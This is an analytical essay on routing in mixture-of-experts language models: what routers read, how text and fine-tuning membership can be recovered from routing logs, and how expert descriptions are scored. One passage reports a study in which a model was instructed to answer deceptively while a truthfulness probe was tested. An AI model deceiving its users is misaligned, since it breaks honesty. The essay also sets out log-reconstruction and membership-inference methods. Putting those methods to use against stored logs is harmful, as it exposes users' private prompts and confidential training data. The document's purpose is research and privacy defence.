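In a better-controlled comparison, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*) trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting point, one with a balancing penalty and the other with balancing biases. They measured the cosine similarity between the router's rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages at three layers were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases.

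Router rows can resemble one another without contradicting Proposition 2, which only requires every row to produce the same score for μ. The resemblance may suggest that the router has learned a shared direction, but a component common to all rows adds the same amount to every score and so does not affect the ranking.

I would not put the whole difference down to balancing, though.

The penalised model also had a z-loss, a second penalty that discourages large scores. For any one token, the balancing penalty's adjustments to the rows cancel out across the experts, but the z-loss pushes all the rows in the same direction. The z-loss may therefore account for part of the similarity.

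The proposition implies that routing logs may show little sign of a property that nearly all training tokens share, even if the property is important to the model's computation.

### Splitting the hidden state

In the two-expert example, adding (2, −1) to a hidden state changes neither score, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this property to divide any hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't. In the example, the readable part lies along A's row. Its size is A's score divided by the squared length of the row, which is 1² + 2² = 5:

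readable part of (4, 3) = (10 ÷ 5) × (1, 2) = (2, 4)

unreadable part = (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1)

The same calculation splits (0, 5) into (2, 4) and (−2, 1). The two hidden states have the same readable part, so the router gives them the same scores.

A real router has dozens or hundreds of rows, which usually aren't perpendicular. Ye and colleagues therefore apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix. This yields perpendicular vectors of length one, v₁ to vᵣ, from which every row can be built:

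readable part = (v₁·x)v₁ + (v₂·x)v₂ + … + (vᵣ·x)vᵣ

The rest of x is perpendicular to every row, so it adds exactly zero to every score. The split requires no training data and holds for any hidden state.

The part of the input that the router can use has at most one dimension per expert. That is 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share is between 1% and 6% in all six models Ye and colleagues studied.

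Even this split slightly overstates what can affect the selection, because only differences between scores matter. Adding (2, −1) to both rows of the example makes them (3, 1) and (1, −3). The two rows now span the whole plane, so every hidden state would count as fully readable under the split. But the scores for (4, 3) are now 15 and −5, still 20 apart, and the router's choice is unchanged for every hidden state. Labzin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average row from each row. The resulting rows span at most one dimension fewer than the number of experts. In all four models they tested, the part of the hidden state within that span was enough to reproduce the selected experts exactly.

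### Predicting an expert without affecting it

Ye and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's top-ranked expert from one part of its hidden state. They used about two million tokens of web text. The figures are approximate and cover the six models.

| Part of the hidden state | Accuracy for this layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
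| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% mostly confirms that the split works, since the readable part determines the scores. The other result is more instructive. The unreadable part cannot influence this layer's selection, but a probe given only that part still predicts the right expert 67% of the time. Both parts come from the same token in the same context, so each contains information about the other.

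This is a serious problem for any argument from correlation. Syntax or subject could predict an expert very well even if the router did not respond to it, because the information about it could lie entirely in the unreadable part and tend to occur alongside whatever the router did read.

Ye and colleagues interpret the last column as a hand-off, in which experts turn content that one router can't read into the signal that the next router reads. The readable part still holds a lot of information about the next layer's choice. It predicts that choice correctly 35% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for guessing among 32 to 128 equally popular experts. The paper's description of it as holding almost no information is too strong.

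Labzin and colleagues also found more continuity between layers when they rotated the axes of each layer's readable part to match the layers as closely as possible. One linear rule for all layers then explained 39% to 71% of the variation in the next layer's readable part, compared with 3% to 22% without the rotation. So some of the apparent change from layer to layer is similar information in different directions. But the information that carries over best is coarse. In OLMoE, the rule explained 70% of the variation when they kept only two dimensions, but those two dimensions recovered only 32% of the selected experts.

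A researcher can test whether a router uses a piece of information by removing it and recomputing the scores. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) applies this test to modified routers that read an additional vector, called a state, alongside the hidden state. Removing the state's contribution while holding the hidden state fixed changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in a SmolLM2 model and 69.9% in a Gemma model, which shows that these routers use the state.

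The same test works on an ordinary router. Suppose that in the two-expert example the second number represents how strongly a token resembles a place name. Setting it to zero turns (4, 3) into (4, 0), which lowers A's score from 10 to 4 and raises B's from −10 to −4. The feature supplied six of A's ten points, but A still scores higher without it. Changing (0, 5) to (0, 0) leaves both scores at zero, so A's lead for that token came entirely from the feature. The two tokens had identical scores and would have identical log entries. In a real model, the hard part is finding a direction that represents place names and nothing else.

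### The expert reads everything

The selected expert receives the whole hidden state, including the part that did not affect the router's choice. Expert A gets the same routing weight for (4, 3) and (0, 5), but it may compute very different vectors from them. A router could pick an expert because a token names a place, and the expert's output could then depend mainly on whether the text is in English or French. Knowing why the router chose an expert is therefore not enough to know what the expert did.

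The two are related, though, and Ahrac and colleagues give a reason. When a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the expert's row in the router and the expert's input weights along the direction of the token's hidden state, so both come to reflect the tokens the expert has processed. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the trained router with a running average of each expert's past hidden states and sent each token to the experts whose averages its hidden state most resembled. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6%. A router row may therefore be more like a summary of past tokens than a detector for one feature.

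They also tested whether experts use the same information as the router. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they kept the selected experts and routing weights fixed but removed each expert's router direction from its input. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions derived from the expert's own weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction increased the prediction error, by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase for the comparison directions. In the remaining layer, the error fell slightly. The router direction usually ranked between second and fifth among the 33, so it matters to the expert's computation, but at least one other direction usually matters more.

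### Paths over several layers

One choice among 32 experts can separate tokens only coarsely. Ye and colleagues argue that a sequence of such choices is much more informative because each router responds to different directions in its input. They plotted the top-ranked expert at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 occurrences of ":". The colons marked a variable's type in Python, introduced a list or statement, or separated hours from minutes. Each of these uses had a visibly different group of paths through the experts.

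The token is the same in all three cases, so its identity can't explain the difference. The token's function might explain it, but so might the neighbouring text, as with the two senses of "bank". A colon in Python has code around it, and a colon in a time has digits.

Ye and colleagues also collected paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens on the same path often had related meanings across languages. "Overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for it, and "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared another with the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

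To test whether the readable part groups tokens this way, they sorted tokens at each of these layers into 32 clusters, using the readable part, the unreadable part or the whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer and drew ten tokens from each group. Groups from the readable part contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 from the unreadable part and 1.4 from the whole hidden state. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. Groups from the unreadable part were interpretable mostly because they repeated one token, whereas groups from the readable part contained different tokens with a common function.

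This is good evidence about the readable part but weaker evidence about logs, because the clusters come from the vectors, while a log contains only the experts selected from those vectors.

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) separately found paths in their own models that mostly carried punctuation, personal names, words for time, or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". They also report that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the possible paths. However, 16 experts and 24 layers allow about 10²⁹ paths, so any realistic number of tokens would occupy a tiny fraction of them.

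Their counts show that tokens rarely share a complete path. In the model with ordinary routing, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, even counting only the top-ranked expert at each layer. Only 0.92 million tokens repeated an earlier token's path, so at most about 26% of tokens shared a path with any other. An investigator who looked up a complete path from a log would usually find no other token that took it. Matches are more likely over shorter stretches, such as the nine layers that Ye and colleagues used, but they are also less specific.

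### Does depth settle the question of token identity?

Ye and colleagues also probed both parts of the hidden state for language, token identity and position in the text. Information about all three was mainly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers, and the readable part held more of it near the start and end of the model. They conclude that routing through the core of the network does not depend on these surface features. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenMoE, where the same token went to the same few experts in almost any context, and with OLMoE, where one expert at layer 7 of 16 was the top choice for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq".

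Layer depth explains some of the conflict. Earlier comparisons of one word in different contexts suggested that context matters more in later layers, and *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* measures the change layer by layer. The study used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write hundreds of C programs from one prompt, aligned pairs of programs, and calculated the Jaccard index of the experts selected at matching positions. The figures below are for programs that compiled to different machine instructions. Random selection would give an index of about 0.016.

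| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Between layers 0 and 14, the expert overlap for the same token falls and the overlap for different tokens more than doubles. The overlap is still much higher for the same token at layer 14, with roughly five of eight experts shared across programs, compared with about three for different tokens. All the programs answer one request, so the context hardly varies, and a wider range of texts might reduce the difference further.

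The rest of the conflict may come from what the probes measured. The token probe covered only the 100 most common tokens, and common tokens such as ":" tend to have several functions. "Iraq" nearly always names a country, so a router that responded only to function would still send it to the same expert almost every time. The readable part is also much smaller than the unreadable part, so it would probably hold less information about token identity even if the router made heavy use of it.

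The readable part of the hidden state still holds information about the token. The router's scores depend on the hidden state only through this part, so if "Iraq" goes to one expert 95% of the time, the readable part at that layer must carry whatever distinguishes "Iraq" from tokens that go elsewhere. Small amounts of information from dozens of layers can add up, which is why researchers have been able to reconstruct text from routes alone.

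## Recovering the original text from the log

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained neural networks to turn routing logs back into text. Given only the expert numbers for passages of 32 tokens, their best network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

Nuriyev and Kulp used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and routes each token to 4 of 32 experts in each layer. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in 32-token pieces, without generating any new text, and recorded which four experts each token used at each layer. The log therefore holds 96 expert IDs per token and no routing weights, scores or outputs. They then trained two decoders on pairs of text and log, and tested them on 10 million other tokens from the same collection.

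The simpler decoder, a small feed-forward network, predicted each token from that token's 96 numbers alone. Its top prediction was correct 63.1% of the time, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 84.3% of the time. For the other decoder, a transformer that predicted each token from the log of the whole passage, these figures were 91.2% and 94.8%.

Access to the whole passage can help the decoder in two ways. Because of attention, the rows after a token contain some information about it. The decoder also learns which words tend to occur together and can use this to fill gaps. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so part of the rise from 63.1% to 91.2% may come from the decoder's knowledge of English rather than from the log.

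An accuracy of 91.2% leaves about three wrong tokens in a passage of 32. If errors were independent, only about 5% of passages would be recovered without errors. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real share higher. But a wrong token could be a name or a number, so a reconstruction can reliably show what a text was about and still get an important detail wrong.

### How many bits a log can hold

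A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary takes log₂ 201,088, or about 17.6 bits, if all are equally common. Real text needs fewer bits per token on average, because some tokens are much more common than others.

The most that a log could hold follows from the number of possible selections:

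possible sets per layer = (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

bits per layer = log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.13

bits per token = 24 × 15.13 ≈ 363

A log that also listed the four experts in order of their scores could hold up to 473 bits.

A layer would reach 15.13 bits of entropy only if it used all 35,960 sets equally often. Nuriyev and Kulp measured how far real routing falls short by counting how often each set occurred at each layer and calculating the entropy. The entropies of the 24 layers added up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 per layer. A layer with that entropy is about as varied as one that uses 380 sets equally often.

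Even 206 bits is an upper limit, because adding up the bits from each layer counts shared information more than once. Nuriyev and Kulp found that the selections in layers 1 to 7 predict one another well, while those around layer 11 have less in common with the selections in neighboring layers.

Measuring all the layers jointly would avoid the double counting but take far too much text. Gu and colleagues measured the complete paths of their 7.18 million tokens this way and got 22.2 bits. A sample of that size can't give more than log₂ 7,180,000, or 22.8 bits, however varied the paths are, so their figure mostly reflects the size of the sample.

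The evidence that logs identify tokens comes from the decoders. The 206 bits are nearly twelve times the number needed to specify a token, but they don't by themselves show that anyone can recover the text. Some of them reflect the context, and Nuriyev and Kulp warn against treating the total as information about the token's identity.

### How uninformative experts add up

A log of expert selections nearly determines the text, even though many experts receive such a mixture of tokens that a single selection reveals very little.

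Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and each layer divides them evenly among four experts. One expert's 16 tokens might include "Paris", "run", "7" and a semicolon. Knowing which expert handled a token at one layer leaves 16 candidates. If the next layer divides the vocabulary in an unrelated way, knowing the expert there leaves four, and a third such layer leaves one. The three expert numbers together identify the token, even though no expert has a speciality that a person could name.

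In real routing, context can send the same token to different experts, but the evidence still accumulates across layers. Suppose the selection recorded at every layer is twice as likely for "France" as for "Spain". One layer gives odds of only two to one, but 24 independent layers would give odds of 2²⁴, or about 17 million to one. The layers aren't independent, so the true odds would be lower. Ye and colleagues' argument about expert paths relies on the same accumulation.

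In gpt-oss-20b, the experts selected at one layer cannot uniquely identify every token. Each layer has only 35,960 possible selections for a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, so many entries would have to share a selection even if the router used every possible selection and ignored context.

### Where the result may not hold

Nuriyev and Kulp used short passages and did not systematically test inputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens, which are normal for current models. They gave their decoders data from all 24 layers and did not train one on a partial log. They also did not test a decoder on a different model, where it would probably fail without retraining because expert 17 in one model has nothing to do with expert 17 in another. Text that the model writes itself, or text unlike the web pages in the collection, could be easier or harder to recover.

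These are mostly limits of the decoders. A decoder's success shows that the log contains information about the text, but a better decoder might succeed where one fails. Replacing some of the expert numbers with random ones lowered the accuracy, but not to zero, so errors in the log don't necessarily prevent recovery. A log reconstructed on a different engine would therefore probably still reveal much of the text, even though Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of router decisions differed between engines.

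There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model's internal states to preserve its input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers built from smooth functions, two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states at one layer. Their method works through the prompt from the first position to the last, trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed hidden state.

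The proof doesn't extend to routing logs, because top-k selection isn't smooth and many different hidden states lead to the same four experts. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the text can be recovered from a log.

### Routing weights as a summary of meaning

Routing can also show which texts are similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) made an embedding by joining the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token, from every layer, into one list. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so its list has 1,024 numbers.

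They compared this list with the usual choice, the last token's hidden state at the final layer, on 20 datasets covering six kinds of task, such as grouping texts by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also combined the two by adding the similarities each gave. In half of the tests, they put the text into a template that asks for its meaning in one word. The table gives average scores out of 100.

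| Model | Text alone: hidden state | routing | both | With template: hidden state | routing | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

The routing probabilities alone were slightly better than the final hidden state in three of the six comparisons and clearly worse in the other three. Combining the two gave the best result in all six, so the routing probabilities contain useful information that the final hidden state lacks. One likely reason is that they come from every layer.

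The template always ends in the same words, so the last token is the same for every text, and any difference in its routing must come from the context before it. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, the similarity between two sentences' routing at this token still had an average rank correlation of about 0.60 with the reference ratings of the sentences' similarity.

An ordinary log would probably do worse, because it lacks the probabilities that Li and Zhou used.

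### What a stored log gives away

Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should handle expert selections the same way they handle the text. If a company deletes a conversation after 30 days but keeps its routing log, someone may still be able to recover much of the conversation. For an open model, anyone can make training data for a decoder by running public text through the model. The rules for reading, keeping and deleting prompts should therefore also cover the log.

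Keeping only totals per expert gives some protection because it discards the order of the tokens, but the totals can still reveal what a text is about. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, counted how often each OLMoE expert ran over a prompt and the first 32 tokens of the answer. From these counts, a simple classifier identified whether a prompt concerned code, mathematics, a story or a factual question 92.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. The test used only 80 prompts. Differences in vocabulary could account for much of the accuracy, but the counts would still reveal private information about the prompt.

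Genetic data can leak in the same way. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system for running a genome model on encrypted data, in which the coordinating computer still needs the number of tokens each expert receives. A classifier using 192 of these counts picked the right source among 16 groups of organisms 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding the counts lowered the accuracy to 25%.

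A log is more sensitive than the text in one respect, because it can help show whether the text was in the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), which the text alone can't. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a classifier that used the model's output probabilities, set to wrongly flag at most 1% of the texts that were not in the data. For OLMoE fine-tuned on scientific papers, it identified 86.9% of the texts that were. Adding the average routing probabilities raised this to 95.3%, and adding only the counts of selected experts raised it to 94.0%. Across three models and three kinds of text, the counts added between 2.8 and 10.4 percentage points.

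The extra leakage was about as large when the developer left the router unchanged during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, and the router's choices still depend on them. So if the fine-tuning data are confidential, protecting routing logs only as well as the prompts may not be enough.

Tan and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the averages. Enough noise to cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6 also lowered the correlation with the true averages to 0.59. None of their settings both removed the leakage and kept the record accurate. An organization that wants logs detailed enough for an audit will probably have to protect them by restricting access.

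### Why recovering the prompt doesn't explain the answer

Because the original text can be recovered from a routing log, the log is both sensitive and good evidence of what a model processed. If an operator claims that a log belongs to a certain prompt, an investigator can use a decoder to check whether the two match. A log might also reveal text that is missing from the saved conversation, such as standing instructions that the user never saw. The investigator could then run the request again without those instructions to test whether they help explain the model's answer.

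The decoder recovers only the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains everything that happens afterward, so the hidden states contain no information about the input that the input itself lacks. The same is true of the log. Recovering the prompt from it doesn't help someone who already has the prompt and the answer understand why one led to the other.

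With a perfect decoder, anyone who had the model could predict the answer from the log by running the recovered prompt. This wouldn't show that the choice of experts affected the answer. Suppose that all the experts in every layer are copies of one another, an extreme version of the interchangeable pair that Jin and colleagues describe. The router would still send different tokens to different experts, and a decoder could recover the text from the log as well as before. But because the chosen experts' weights sum to one, each layer's output would be the same whichever experts the router chose, so its choices would have no effect on the answer.

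The experts in a real model differ, but a real log also contains entries that can't affect the answer, such as the last layer's entries for every prompt token except the final one. These entries may still help a decoder recover the prompt.

Researchers who train probes on hidden states face the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, notes that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that the model never uses again. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured how much this can matter in Gemma-2-9B, a model without experts. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and studied a probe that reads truthfulness from its hidden states. They split the hidden states into thousands of features and ranked the features by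 how much the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not especially to the model changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

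An expert whose selection reveals almost nothing about the text could still have a large effect on the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar pattern in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image showing the objects, but replacing those states changed the model's prediction. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same parts, but replacing the hidden states no longer changed the prediction.

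## Describing an expert in words and testing the description

An entry such as "layer 20, expert 17" helps explain an answer only if someone can say what that expert does. A decoder can recover text from expert numbers, but people need a description in words to understand them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), too many to describe by hand, so researchers use language models to write and check the descriptions.

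Two teams described experts in words and tested the descriptions in 2026. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, hold that most experts perform one narrow task, which a single sentence can describe, while Lasy and colleagues hold that each expert serves many unrelated features of the text. Their scores also look incompatible, mostly above 0.8 in one study and around 0.5 to 0.6 in the other.

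### Writing and scoring a description

Automatic labelling needs two language models, or one model in two roles. The explainer reads text snippets with an expert's tokens marked and describes what they have in common. The scorer gets this description and new snippets, and judges which snippets fit it. The expert ran on the marked tokens in only some of these new snippets. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed this test, called detection, for units smaller than experts.

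The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the scorer's picks in which the expert ran. Recall is the share that the scorer picked out of all the snippets in which the expert ran.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expert ran in 10 of 20 snippets, and the scorer picks eight, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

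F1 penalizes descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds only to pets. Their six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. "Dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat, for an F1 of 0.80. "Pet" has perfect precision and recall, for an F1 of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct description's matches or doubling their number. F1 was one of five measures that reliably fell in both cases.

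### Experts with one narrow task

Herbst and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on neuron activity to recognize 58 properties of tokens, such as being a verb or standing in the denominator of a fraction. The classifiers often needed only one neuron from an expert in mixture-of-experts models, but usually needed several neurons in ordinary models. They infer that an expert's neurons tend to handle one concept each. Since the router also restricts which tokens an expert receives, the expert as a whole should have a role that people can describe.

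The comparison favours models with many experts, because it uses the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about a million neurons between them. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model in the comparison, has 32 feed-forward networks with about 350,000 neurons. Even if each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert has a single purpose, those purposes could be unrelated, so the expert as a whole might not have a single purpose.

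The descriptions are more direct evidence. Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens from the Pile, in 32-token snippets, through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they kept the 40 snippets in which it made its largest contributions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, wrote a description of the expert from 20 of these snippets and the tokens that the expert's output made more likely. The same model then scored the description using ten of the other snippets, mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer. The team did this for about 1,100 experts across 14 layers. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

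Many of the roles are very specific. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names, and another works on patent and legal citations. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, whose description scored a perfect 1, closes brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical formulas. It raises the probability of a closing brace when a formula contains an open one.

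Herbst and colleagues then compared the tokens an expert receives with those it promotes, meaning those its output makes more likely. They sorted the vocabulary into groups of related tokens and measured how far each expert's mix of groups departed from its layer's average. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no groups in common. The table gives the results for three OLMoE experts with the vocabulary sorted into 5,000 groups.

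| Expert | Described role | F1 | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Rules and terms of role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

An expert that drew half its tokens from groups making up 2% of the layer's average mix would score at least 0.26. The LaTeX expert's score of 0.065 means it receives close to the average mix. Herbst and colleagues conclude that such experts specialize in what they promote rather than in what they receive.

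A routing log records only what each expert received. Most of the log entries for the LaTeX expert are very probably unrelated to closing LaTeX brackets, even though that description of the expert has a perfect score.

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But dividing groups into smaller ones can never lower this kind of score, so some rise is inevitable. The low scores with ten groups would count against subject experts if those groups were subjects, but the paper's only example of one is a group of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". An expert for biology could score low because none of the ten groups is about biology.

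### Experts that serve many features

Lasy and colleagues started from the features of a hidden state that affect the router's choice. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions for each token. Each direction is called a feature. The dictionaries for OLMoE have 32,768 features, of which the autoencoder uses 32 per token. With invented names and numbers, it might rebuild the hidden state at "France" like this:

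hidden state ≈ 4.1 × (country name) + 2.3 × (follows "of") + 1.7 × (question about geography) + …

The autoencoder finds the directions, and a language model then names each feature from snippets in which it is active. Because the autoencoder can use so few features at a time, each tends to correspond to one property that people can describe, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. The autoencoder rebuilds the hidden states imperfectly, missing about 22% of their variation at layer 15 of OLMoE.

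For each expert, the team estimated how much each feature helped to lift the expert's score above the cut-off for selection, and took the 20 most important features. A language model described these features, and an algorithm sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features had nothing to do with one another, they would occupy about

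50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 clusters

where (49/50)²⁰ is the chance that all 20 features miss a particular cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

Both averages are roughly two-thirds of the way from a single domain to random assignment. Experts therefore cover much more than one cluster, but their features are still more closely related than randomly chosen features would be. Expecting an expert to cover only one cluster is also a strict standard, because fifty clusters might separate anatomy from diseases, and an expert that does specialize in medicine would then cover several.

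The clusters describe the text that features respond to, so an expert with one task could also have features in many clusters. For example, a model has to close LaTeX brackets after vectors, subscripts and fractions, and each case may have its own feature. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that look alike or tokens that need similar processing. Their count is therefore better evidence against experts that specialize in whole subjects than against the task experts that Herbst and colleagues propose.

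Another experiment shows more directly that routing depends on many features. A simple classifier that used all of a token's active features predicted the experts selected at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an average F1 of 0.73. With only one feature per token, the score fell to 0.19. The method works less well in some layers, such as layer 16, where the autoencoder was least accurate and the full set of features reached only 0.44.

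Lasy and colleagues also suggest why training might put unrelated features in the same expert. Features that are often active at once would interfere with each other inside an expert, so it is easier for features that are rarely active together to share one. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which they chose at random, fits this idea. Its description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

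In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) suggest testing the proposal with a separate dictionary for each expert. They trained such dictionaries on the experts' outputs at one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 52% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 39% when the researchers reshuffled the pairing of dictionaries and experts for every text. So each expert's output has consistent patterns of its own, partly because the architecture confines it to at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the dictionaries' features, so the experiment doesn't show how many subjects or tasks an expert handles.

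To write its descriptions, Lasy's team gave the explainer examples for 45 features per expert. Each feature was active in all of its snippets, but the router selected the expert in only some of them. This contrast helps the explainer identify what else affects whether the router selects the expert. The table gives the average F1 scores, including those for descriptions that the team produced with Herbst and colleagues' method and scored in its own test.

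| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on features scored about 65% higher than token lists. Lasy and colleagues had reported the improvement as 57% in their ICML abstract.

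The scorer, a language model, appears to judge snippets about as reliably as a person does. Two people and the scorer each judged the same 150 snippets. The two people agreed with each other on 81%, and the scorer agreed with them on 86%. However, the sample covered only 25 experts in one layer.

### Why the scores clash

Part of the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 comes from the proportion of snippets in which the expert ran. Herbst and colleagues used ten snippets in which it ran and ten in which it didn't. Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85, which is closer to ordinary text, since OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both select a given expert for 12.5% of tokens on average.

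A scorer that ignored the description and always answered "active" would have perfect recall in both tests. Its precision would be 10/20 in one and 15/100 in the other:

balanced test: 2 × 0.50 × 1 ÷ (0.50 + 1) = 0.67

unbalanced test: 2 × 0.15 × 1 ÷ (0.15 + 1) = 0.26

A score of 0.8 in the balanced test is therefore less impressive than it looks, and a score of 0.49 in the unbalanced test is more impressive than it looks. The token lists scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b, which is barely better than always answering "active".

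The same description can also get very different scores. Suppose it fits 80% of the snippets in which the expert ran and 15% of the others.

| | 10 active, 10 inactive | 15 active, 85 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong picks | 1.5 | 12.75 |
| Active snippets missed | 2 | 3 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The imbalance can't explain the whole gap. A description with an F1 of 0.8 in the balanced test would score at least 0.41 in the unbalanced one if it still fit the same shares of active and inactive snippets. In Lasy and colleagues' test, the descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method averaged only 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19% of them scored zero.

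The choice of examples probably explains much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested descriptions on different snippets, but all the active ones came from the same top 40 out of about 62,500. Lasy and colleagues tested on snippets in which the expert ran, however small its contribution. Paulo and colleagues had already compared these approaches on features from sparse autoencoders. They found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were more specific but missed more of the weaker activations, which a test on strong examples alone would not have shown.

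Oikarinen and colleagues found a related weakness when they made correct descriptions too broad by adding random matches until each had twice as many. Correlation, another common measure, fell for 99.9% of units when they sampled evenly from all inputs, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations. Even a good measure can therefore miss an overly broad description if the test relies heavily on strong activations.

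Some of Herbst and colleagues' failures show how a few striking examples can mislead the explainer. It described expert 10 in layer 15 of OLMoE as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, apparently because of words such as "defeat" and "prevail". The expert promoted all kinds of verbs, including "pull", "call" and "raise". The scorer picked only correct snippets but missed nine in ten of those in which the expert was active, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

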